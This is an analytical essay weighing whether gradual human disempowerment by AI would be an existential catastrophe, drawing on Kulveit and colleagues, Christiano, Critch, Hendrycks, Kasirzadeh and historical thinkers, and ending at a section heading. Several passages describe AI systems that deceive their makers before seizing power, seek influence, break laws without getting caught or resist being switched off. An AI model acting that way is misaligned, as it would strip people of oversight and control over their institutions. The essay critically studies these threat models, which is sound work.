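# Could the Spread of AI End Human Agency? The Arguments For and Against Calling It a Catastrophe

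## What human agency over large systems means

Human agency is people's ability to set goals and bring about outcomes through their own decisions. People exercise it individually, when they take a job or move house, and together, through parliaments, firms, unions and courts. Much of modern life depends on systems too large for any one person to steer, such as national economies, states, power grids and disease control. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that people could permanently lose influence over these systems, and so over society, by handing work and decisions to AI in many small steps, without a sudden takeover by machines. This is usually called gradual disempowerment. Those who take it most seriously class it with human extinction. Others reply that it would happen slowly, that the fear is exaggerated, or that people can prevent it.

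### Individual and collective agency

Agency is a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it through seven capacities rather than a single definition. These are representing one's surroundings and options, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from results, and doing all this more or less free of outside control. A sponge larva looking for a place to anchor on a reef has a little agency, and a person has far more. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can also be capable of agency itself.

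Collective agency is the capacity of people acting together to decide what happens to shared institutions, resources and surroundings. It is not the sum of individual agency. A fishing quota, for example, takes a choice away from each boat but gives the fleet a control over the stock that no boat had alone. Millions of people could also each gain agency while together deciding less and less. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND who helped to build a mathematical model of how agency erodes, says in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that AI has in many ways enlarged his own agency, since he can now write software he could never have written before, but he worries about the agency of groups.

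### Choice, influence and reversal

A bank that lends to small businesses might start with a loan officer who reads the accounts, meets the owner and approves or refuses each loan. The bank might then install an AI system that recommends a decision on each application, which the officer can accept or override. Later the system might make the decisions without her, leaving the remaining staff to deal with complaints.

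The officer has a choice when more than one answer is open to her and nobody else decides which she gives. She has influence when what she does makes a difference to who gets credit. Under the second arrangement, she can have a choice each time and still have very little influence. This would happen if, for example, she had four minutes for each file and answered to her manager for every override that went wrong, and so accepted nearly every recommendation.

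Her influence can shrink further without her noticing. Boudreaux uses the term "agenda control" for cases where an AI system shapes the options people see but casts no vote of its own. If the bank's system screens out half the applications before the officer opens her queue, she will never learn of the borrowers she might have backed.

People just as often influence a system without choosing what it does. Borrowers do not choose a bank's lending policy, but the bank needs borrowers, so a policy that drives them all to a rival will not last.

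Handing decisions to AI also becomes harder to reverse over time. In the first year of automatic lending, the board could probably return the decisions to staff. After twenty years, the people who knew how to judge a bakery from its accounts have retired, the bank's pricing depends on getting answers in seconds, and rivals would take its customers while it retrained staff. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a sceptical essay from 2023, also uses lending as an example: the fewer such judgements people make, the worse they are likely to become at making them. Boudreaux lists three obstacles to reversal for society at large: lost skill, the cost of removing AI from so many decision-making structures and, in the extreme case, the need for AI systems already in control to hand power back.

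Delegation differs from disempowerment in that it can be reversed. A bank's board that hands individual loan decisions to an AI system but could take them back next month has lost nothing permanently. If the board still sets the policy on how much to lend, to whom and at what risk, it may even have gained control, because a change in its instructions affects every borrower at once, while a loan officer can change only one decision at a time. This holds only as long as the board can tell whether the system is following its instructions and can act if it is not.

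### Explicit and implicit influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) divides people's influence over institutions into two kinds. Explicit influence works through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, regulating and boycotting. Implicit influence exists because institutions need people's labour, taxes, spending or service, even if no one intends to influence them.

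The bank is subject to both. A regulator can fine it and customers can close their accounts in protest. It also needs officers who turn up for work, depositors who earn enough to save, and borrowers whose shops have customers. Governments are in a similar position. They need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a population that mostly obeys the law without constant policing. Officials can apply a harsh rule leniently, and soldiers can refuse an order.

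The two kinds depend on each other. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works because the employer needs the strikers. Loan officers can't put pressure on a bank by striking if it no longer needs them. A vote has legal force of its own, but somebody still has to carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. One can accept their distinction but doubt that the implicit kind matters more, a claim their wider argument relies on heavily.

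### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer, but their share of influence over outcomes shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which wages fall towards zero as a share of national income and AI systems make a growing proportion of the decisions about what to build and buy, while people live comfortably on investments or state payments. They compare this to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and circulate their art but remain marginal within the states that surround them.

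Absolute disempowerment means that people lose so much influence that they may be unable to meet even their basic needs. For example, if AI-run businesses can outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, food and housing could become unaffordable even in a fast-growing economy. The definitions don't imply that relative disempowerment must become absolute, so anyone who thinks it will needs a further argument.

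### Why it could count as a catastrophe though nobody dies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and his definition has never required deaths. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguished "endurable" harms, which victims recover from or find ways to cope with, from "terminal" ones, which either annihilate them or permanently ruin their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. His examples of terminal harms include a lifetime in prison for a person and permanent enslavement for a people. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) defines the term as covering both premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. An existential catastrophe, then, is human extinction or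 a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

A prisoner serving a life sentence may be warm, fed and safer than he was outside, but he has permanently lost the lives he could have led. By the same argument, humanity would lose a large part of its potential if people lost their influence, because that part lies in futures they could choose and bring about. If the loss were permanent, no later generation could put it right. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that the loss would be enormous even if living standards never fell below today's.

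The second step is the one to question, because people might not need influence to get a good future. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, grants that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems expertly running a society of happy people. It also grants that humanity might one day knowingly leave the future to AI successors it thought worthy. But the organisation fears a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse.

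Alarm about losing human agency mixes two separate arguments. The first is that governing themselves is part of what makes people's lives go well, so losing that permanently is a great harm whatever follows. The second is that influence matters as insurance, because people without it cannot correct the next thing that goes wrong. The insurance argument will persuade readers who care little for self-government, but under it the size of the disaster depends on how institutions would behave once people had lost influence over them.

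Philosophers have not agreed on what "existential catastrophe" means. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to and surveys rival definitions, some based on how events turn out and others on the prospects beforehand. If humans lost control slowly, then under a definition based on prospects, the catastrophe could occur on the day the loss became irreversible, while everyone was still comfortable. Under a definition based on outcomes, nobody could be sure it was a catastrophe until much later.

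### From Butler to the present

The idea is older than computers. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was gaining ground on people "day by day", and predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, an argument that closely anticipates implicit influence. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that was impossible, Butler added, people had already built something they could not destroy and were "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". The letter's tone is mocking, but its point about reversal is serious.

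Nearly a century later, Butler's warning was taken up by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought the warning had become more pressing because machines now did some of the thinking. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of training. His main concern was that if a machine acts faster than people can understand it, their criticism may come too late to be useful. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use such machines had better be quite sure that the purpose they put in is the one they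 really want.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, extended this idea from single machines to whole societies. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and the goals people hold. Police can reduce reported crime without reducing crime, and an investor's wealth can grow on paper while his control over resources does not. Machine learning makes the measurable goals much easier to pursue. Christiano expected people to patch the gaps for a while, until the patching became too complicated for human reasoning. Society would then go out "with a whimper", as people got richer, experts disagreed about whether anything was wrong, and human intentions gradually stopped determining society's direction. The second part of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and a sudden breakdown, "with a bang".

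Kulveit and colleagues gave the slow version its present name in January 2025 and also changed the scenario. Christiano was describing what would happen if developers failed to build aligned AI, meaning systems that do what their developer or user wants. In the 2025 paper, even if every system followed its instructions, people could still lose their influence because institutions had stopped needing them.

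### Sudden takeover and ordinary powerlessness

In the more familiar picture of AI disaster, an AI system with its own goals deceives its makers for a time, then abruptly acts to gain an advantage that people cannot undo. Gradual disempowerment can happen without an adversary or a single moment when control passes. In 80,000 Hours' account, the firms and politicians who first adopt AI succeed, and their competitors copy them. A corporate board finds only later that overruling its AI systems lowers the share price.

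In practice the distinction may be less clear. Replying to comments on his 2019 essay, Christiano agreed that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, lasting perhaps about a year before AI systems controlled military force as well. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it held the last chances to act. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, "the ship has sailed", because people have no other options and the system they have built could stop them from changing course.

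A sceptic might ask what is new, since most people already feel powerless before markets and bureaucracies. A baker whom a human loan officer turned down in 1990 could not change the bank's policy, and probably could not find out what it was. Christiano conceded much of this, writing that in the short run the forces taking control from people would look much like corporate lobbying, or like agents who serve themselves instead of the people they work for.

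Individually, the baker had almost no influence, but bakers, voters and legislators could collectively change banking law, and people staffed the bank, the regulator and the courts that would have to apply the change. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the most brutal states of the past needed people to run them and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Ordinary powerlessness is therefore uneven, and people can, at least in principle, repair it. Gradual disempowerment would remove the means of doing so for everyone, including the people who now appear to be in charge.

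### Three objections

Many critics accept that such a loss is conceivable and dispute how much it should worry anyone. Their replies take three main forms.

One reason for reassurance is that the loss would be slow. If banks, hospitals and ministries take decades to hand over their decisions, people will have time to see what is happening and change course. But this is reassuring only if they do change course, because a slow loss can still be permanent. The machines in Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines" also gain ground day by day.

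Another view is that the danger is overstated. Some critics expect people to stay in charge as owners, voters and supervisors, whatever work AI systems do. Others accept that people will lose something but deny that the loss would be a catastrophe. The *Scientific American* essay takes this second position. It says people may lose judgement, chance encounters and critical thinking, which would make life poorer, but the species would survive. The essay also argues that AI can neither plan a disaster nor access enough infrastructure to cause one. That claim was about the systems of 2023 and has to be rechecked as AI changes.

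The last is that the loss is avoidable. In a 2019 comment exchange with Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the earlier manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly everything. His argument is reassuring if the first outcome is more likely, but it leaves very little room for people who start late to recover slowly.

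## The case that AI's spread could end human influence for good

A January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues is still the fullest statement of the argument these critics reject. That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research, published a version titled *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which, as the title indicates, argues for a view. The January paper draws on economics, history and political science and contains no experiments, so readers have to judge it by its reasoning.

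### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues base the argument on six claims, some about the world today and others about how AI would change it.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. This is an observation, and it allows for terrible exceptions, including genocide.
2. People have both explicit and implicit influence over these institutions. This is an observation too.
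3. If institutions come to need less human work and thought, people will lose influence of both kinds. This is a prediction, with partial precedents in oil-rich states that need little tax from their citizens.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may be better at earning those rewards. The first half is an observation and the second a prediction.
5. Institutions affect one another, so when one stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same. History shows that money, ideas and political power influence each other. That they would spread a general loss of human influence is a prediction.
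6. If several institutions drift away from people's interests together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to stay alive. This is a prediction, joined to a judgement that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument also needs a premise not on the list, that AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, from office work to companionship. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while firms and governments still needed people for a third of their work, those people could strike, resign or refuse orders.

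### Why firms would stop needing people

In most of the modern economy, people make things for other people. The US labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has stayed near 60% for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Both figures come from data that Kulveit and colleagues consulted in December 2024. The two are connected because most people pay for their shopping out of wages. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because they want her money, which she has because somebody pays for her work.

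Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, so they did not break this circle. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI could do both, which would leave displaced workers with no harder job to move into.

A bank that lends to small businesses would face all four pressures they describe. If its rivals use AI to approve loans faster and more cheaply, it loses borrowers until it does the same. Training a loan officer takes years, but once a system judges loans well, the bank can copy it to a thousand branches for the price of the computing. The bank also pays social security contributions for its officers and must follow rules on their pay and safety, while few such obligations apply to software. Once managers expect to automate lending, they stop training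 juniors, and students stop choosing the career. By the time the bank decides whether to automate, it has fewer good officers to compare with the software.

Some of these pressures are firmer than others. Software is inherently cheap to copy, but governments could close the regulatory gap, for example by taxing automated work. Kulveit and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum", since the European Union had already passed its AI Act. But they were right that an employer pays taxes and contributions on a clerk's wages that it does not pay on software. Competition pushes a bank to drop human checks only where the checks cost more than the mistakes they prevent, because a bank that loses heavily to fraud through an unsupervised system will also fall behind its rivals.

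People would lose influence over spending as well as production. AI systems could choose a firm's suppliers, investments and new staff, and steer what households buy. Strikes and boycotts would also become less effective. An industry that people refuse to work in for moral reasons could use AI instead, and boycotts would do less damage if consumers accounted for a smaller share of total spending.

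In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. If the model is right, workers could be doing well shortly before they lose their bargaining power. This also makes the argument hard to test, because rising wages in the early years fit it almost as well as falling wages do.

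### Richer, with a smaller share

The effect on people's incomes depends heavily on who owns the machines. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital, all of them people, receive 40. Output then rises to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%, so wages fall to 50 and capital income rises to 950.

| | At the start | Later, if people own half of capital income | Later, if people own 5% of capital income |
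|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| People's capital income | 40 | 475 | 47.5 |
| People's total income | 100 | 525 | 97.5 |
| People's share of spending power | 100% | 52.5% | 9.75% |

If the economy grows tenfold and people receive half of capital income, they are more than five times richer than before and have a little over half of all spending power. This is relative disempowerment, but few people living through it would call it a disaster. If they receive only 5% of capital income, they have slightly less income than at the start. They break even at about 5.3%, and above that, people as a whole gain income even though wages have almost disappeared as a share of the economy.

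In both versions, wages fall from 60 to 50, so households that live on wages alone become poorer as a group even when humanity as a whole is five times richer. They would need shares, a pension fund or state payments to benefit from the growth.

The example also doesn't specify who receives the rest. If a few thousand very rich people own it, the result is extreme inequality, but humans still direct the economy. Gradual disempowerment requires that humans lose control of the money altogether. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen if AI systems in practice made the decisions on a scale that owners could not follow, or if some systems effectively owned themselves. The example shows that growth alone does not protect people and that ownership might, but it cannot show how likely such a loss of control is.

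### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat it as a selection process in which some ideas spread and last while others die out. Recipes and money spread because they help the people who use them, while other ideas spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. So far every idea has needed people to carry it, which limits the harm it can do, because an idea that ruins its followers tends to run out of people to spread it.

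The limit is loose. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives the example of Nazism, which spread through propaganda and war while millions of the Germans it was meant to benefit died. Even so, the Nazis needed soldiers, clerks and believers.

AI systems already write songs, stories and essays, and recommendation software already influences which of them people see. If AI systems also became a large part of the audience, an idea could spread because it was easy for them to process or pass on, whatever it did to people. Selection among ideas would also speed up. Software that can test thousands of versions of a message in a day will find the most gripping conspiracy theory sooner than a pamphleteer could, and people would have less time to learn to resist it.

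Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI models. Some of those models, including ones from other companies, took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it did little harm. The example is also weaker than they suggest, because Sydney spread largely through people who found it fascinating, and companies adjusted their products to suppress it. It shows that an idea can pass from an AI system through the public into other AI systems, but not that the idea can survive without human interest.

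People would have good reasons to let AI into their culture, even if no one deceived them. Affection, patience and good teaching are scarce, and AI can offer at least a version of them at any hour. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI systems, avoiding them also puts people at a disadvantage, much as going to court without a lawyer does.

The argument about culture has a difficulty that the economic argument lacks. Culture shapes people's wishes as well as serving them, so it is hard to say when a culture has stopped giving people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that one can still compare how different cultures affect human welfare. People could come to love a culture that is made mostly by machines and that they can no longer control. Anyone who calls that loss of control a serious harm must either value control for its own sake or expect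 the culture to harm people later.

### Governments that could manage without citizens

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a large army has a reason to extend political rights. They add that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within about two generations.

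If AI systems did most of the work, the government would raise most of its revenue from the profits they generated. It would then have much less to gain from an educated and prosperous population, and less to lose by cutting back people's rights.

If AI systems replaced officials, they could apply rules with perfect consistency, which would reduce favouritism but also end the leniency officials can show. AI systems might also draft laws too complicated for people to follow without AI help. Elections would continue, but ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says.

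Soldiers and police limit a government most directly. A ruler who treats them too badly, or oppresses the communities they come from too harshly, risks a coup or a refusal to fire. Automated forces would not pose that risk. AI surveillance could also detect a protest while its organisers were still planning it, which would weaken the threat of revolt that restrains even dictators.

Governments are drawn in this direction because they fear falling behind rival states, want cheaper and faster administration, and want officials who do not take bribes or build up power of their own. The public may well approve, since the results could include less crime and better services. An honest government would use such a system to serve people well. But a later, worse government would inherit the same system and face fewer people able to obstruct it.

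Pensioners are a difficulty for this account. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Voting and moral obligation evidently explain some of the support that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to the state's economic need for its citizens. But pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and no democracy has yet had to decide how to treat a population in which almost nobody was needed.

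### Why one institution might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions can influence each other harmfully as easily as helpfully. A parliament could tax automated firms and share out the money, and public opinion could force a reluctant parliament to act. But a company that grows rich by replacing workers could also pay for lobbying and advertising against laws that would protect those workers, much as the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes to smoking.

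Relying on one institution to protect people from AI's effects also concentrates the risk in that institution. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens lose the leverage they had when the government needed their taxes, and it gains leverage over them because they need its payments. Their living standards then depend on its goodwill, just as its reasons for listening to them are weakening.

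Other solutions also fix a problem in one institution by relying more heavily on another that is itself under pressure. If governments protect people from manipulative AI content, they gain more control over what people may say and read. If citizens gain more direct control over government, politics becomes more exposed to beliefs they have picked up from AI-made culture.

Firms, ministries and households also have similar reasons to adopt AI, so all three institutions may weaken at the same time. This matters more than any single link between them, because a country with a captured economy can recover if its state is healthy, as many countries eventually did when they restricted tobacco. Doctors, journalists, judges and voters brought about those restrictions through institutions that the industry had not captured.

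The tobacco case therefore shows that economic power can corrupt politics and culture, but also that people can reverse the damage. To prove that a loss of influence would lead to further losses, Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that the harm spreads faster than people can correct it. They give reasons to fear this, but they don't measure how fast either happens.

### Collapse, production loops and selection

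In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The paper describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many moderate harms gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order among people who no longer trust what they are told, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

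In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people lose control because their institutions break, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions may work extremely well but no longer serve people. Kasirzadeh's scenario can therefore happen with less capable AI, and much of the harm comes from criminals, companies and governments misusing it. People might still be doing most of the essential jobs when their institutions fail.

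Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains how a local failure could become global, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and societies recovered from the pandemic. Her argument therefore supports the possibility of a long global catastrophe better than that of a permanent end to human influence. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) consider irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

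In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which firms adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, property, utilities and manufacturing, increasingly deal with one another because they can negotiate faster that way. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. People enjoy plentiful, cheap goods and find it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to shut them down.

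Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third banks automate to keep up. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Correcting a single company or AI system would not help much, because a competitor would take its place.

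Critch's scenario is narrower than Kulveit and colleagues' account, since in it culture and the state mostly react to industry. It is also less clearly about aligned AI, because Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training, tuned for productive business practice. If the software had followed its owners' wishes, it is not obvious why they would have let production continue after it stopped benefiting them.

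Hendrycks focuses on how competition shapes AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection can occur without genes, as long as individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. Web browsers meet these conditions. Chrome spread because users preferred it, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same foundations as Chrome. AI systems also meet these conditions, since firms use many different ones and copy those that do well.

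Hendrycks expects selection to favour what he calls selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads them at people's expense, whether or not they have any motive. If one company instructs its AI never to break the law and another instructs its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second system has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, adds the example of AI systems that help to build cleverer successors that people understand less well. It concludes that AI systems could become part of society and expand their influence in ways people cannot undo.

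Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even to aligned AI, whereas Hendrycks argues that the systems that follow people's wishes most faithfully lose out to others. He shows convincingly that selection will act on AI. Which traits it will favour is much less certain, because customers do the selecting, as farmers did when they bred cattle to be docile. He says both usefulness and the mere appearance of it are likely to spread, so his prediction is strongest where buyers cannot tell the two apart, or where the harm falls on somebody else. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could restrain the competition.

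### From lost influence to extinction

Extinction is the least supported step in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues spend most of their paper on how people would lose influence and very little on why people would then die. They reason that the loss would be worldwide and permanent and that human life needs substantial resources, so extinction or something like it is plausible. They suggest that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, and that markets might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive, because serving AI-run businesses would pay better.

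*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out a similar path as a flowchart. Companies adopt capable AI widely, people lose economically viable jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The flowchart follows an existing scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it clarifies the steps without adding evidence that they would occur. It also ends in desperate poverty, which is short of extinction.

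Economic growth makes the argument harder to sustain. In the example, suppose that food, shelter and other necessities for everyone cost 10 of the original 100 units. Once output reaches 1,000, the same necessities cost only 1% of it. Even in the bad case, where people receive 5% of capital income, their 97.5 units would pay for their needs more than nine times over. Necessities would have to become almost ten times as expensive relative to other goods before people as a group could not afford them. That could happen, because the supply of land is fixed and an AI economy might use a great deal of it for power stations and factories. But the argument then depends on the future price of land, energy and food, which Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate.

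Poverty would also spread unevenly. People without property would suffer long before landowners did, and countries with fertile soil and strong governments would hold out longer than others. Deaths on a vast scale would be a catastrophe, but extinction would require poverty to reach every landowner and every village that grows its own food, and nobody to step in. A single wealthy person or government that still controlled aligned AI systems and a small part of the world's output could order those systems to keep many people alive.

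Critch describes a way for human influence to end that does not depend on people's incomes. In his stories, industry gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines can do without. Wealth would not protect anyone from a lack of oxygen, so this could in principle kill everyone. It would take industry on a far larger scale than today's, and the damage would be visible for years beforehand. Competition might explain why no single company stops, but it is harder to see why AI systems that still served their owners would not help them agree on a limit in time.

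Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control in a way that leads to its extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and its reliability depends on the reasoning about resources, pollution and war behind it.

The step becomes easier if the AI systems are not aligned. Systems of the kind Hendrycks describes, which expand at people's expense and resist being switched off, could starve people or kill them for getting in the way. But the most distinctive feature of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that it applies to aligned AI, and this version gives that up. The more the argument relies on disobedient AI to reach extinction, the more it resembles a slower version of the takeover that people already feared.

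Proponents of this argument can call the outcome an existential catastrophe even if humans survive. But they must then show that people could never win back their influence and that even a comfortable life without it would be a great enough loss.

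## How the fear compares with the fear of nuclear weapons

A large nuclear war would obviously be a catastrophe, and its deaths would obviously be irreversible. Some people who fear gradual disempowerment therefore compare AI with nuclear weapons to convey how serious they think the danger is. The comparison has roots in the 1950s, when at least one philosopher wrote about the bomb and the loss of human agency together.

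### The first warnings

In December 1954 Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", about what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought an authoritative statement by scientists would be a modest first step towards preventing such a war. That statement, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), had eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein and Linus Pauling. They wrote that the public still thought of the bomb as a destroyer of cities. The world might recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, they argued, but fallout from many hydrogen bombs might kill everybody, and no expert could rule that out.

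The Russell-Einstein Manifesto cited evidence that anyone could understand, because radioactive dust from the test at Bikini had fallen on Japanese fishermen. It also reported that experts' views depended on their knowledge, not their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". People who fear gradual disempowerment cannot point to a comparable event, and AI experts disagree much more about the danger.

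The signatories thought that a ban on nuclear weapons would reduce tension but would not survive the outbreak of war, when each side would rush to build bombs before the other did. They therefore asked governments to give up war itself. Andrew Critch similarly argues that correcting one AI company achieves little while competition continues.

The philosopher Günther Anders wrote about both the atomic bomb and the arrival of television in people's living rooms in *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published in German in 1956. He is best known for the idea of a "Promethean gap", which Fuchs explains in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* as the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine it doing. Anders also described "Promethean shame", the unease people feel when their own machines make them look limited and flawed.

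Anders's ideas fit gradual disempowerment better than the Manifesto does. A bank manager can easily picture one automated loan, but perhaps not a society in which nobody knows how to judge a borrower. A loan officer who feels inferior to the software may defer to it before anyone tells her to. A reviewer in Against the Current (2026) reports that readers now treat Anders as a fundamental thinker for the present. But he described how people relate to their machines, which is not evidence that people will lose control of them.

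### Bill Joy's argument

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that some new technologies would be even harder to control than nuclear weapons. He was writing about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds devices at the scale of molecules.

Building a nuclear weapon requires closely guarded information and raw materials that are almost impossible to get. Chemical and biological weapons also tended to require large-scale programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous damage, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a tiny machine that copies itself could spread across the world after a single laboratory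 accident.

Joy also thought that commerce would make these technologies harder to restrain. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories and could try to keep the results secret, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. They advanced in small steps that each seemed sensible, and nobody made money by publicising the dangers.

He rejected the idea of building defences. A shield against self-copying machines, for example, might malfunction and attack the living things it was meant to protect. The only realistic answer he saw was "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons later reinforced that decision.

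That precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons convention and then secretly ran a vast weapons programme. He did accept that compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks, companies would want to protect their secrets, and scientists would have to be willing to report wrongdoing at great personal sacrifice.

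His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought the breakthrough behind self-copying nanomachines was likely within 20 years, and it has not happened. The most capable AI systems also need huge numbers of advanced chips, so knowledge alone is not enough to build them. But he was right that companies would lead development and that competition would make it hard to stop.

Joy's essay also contains an early description of gradual disempowerment. He quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. They would "drift" into such dependence that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in this reasoning.

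He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people. So the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy is at least 25 years old.

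Joy contrasted nuclear weapons, which require rare materials, with newer technologies that can copy themselves. This difference matters when the threat is a terrorist or an accident, but not in Kaczynski's slower scenario, which requires only that people keep choosing the more convenient option.

### The 2023 statement

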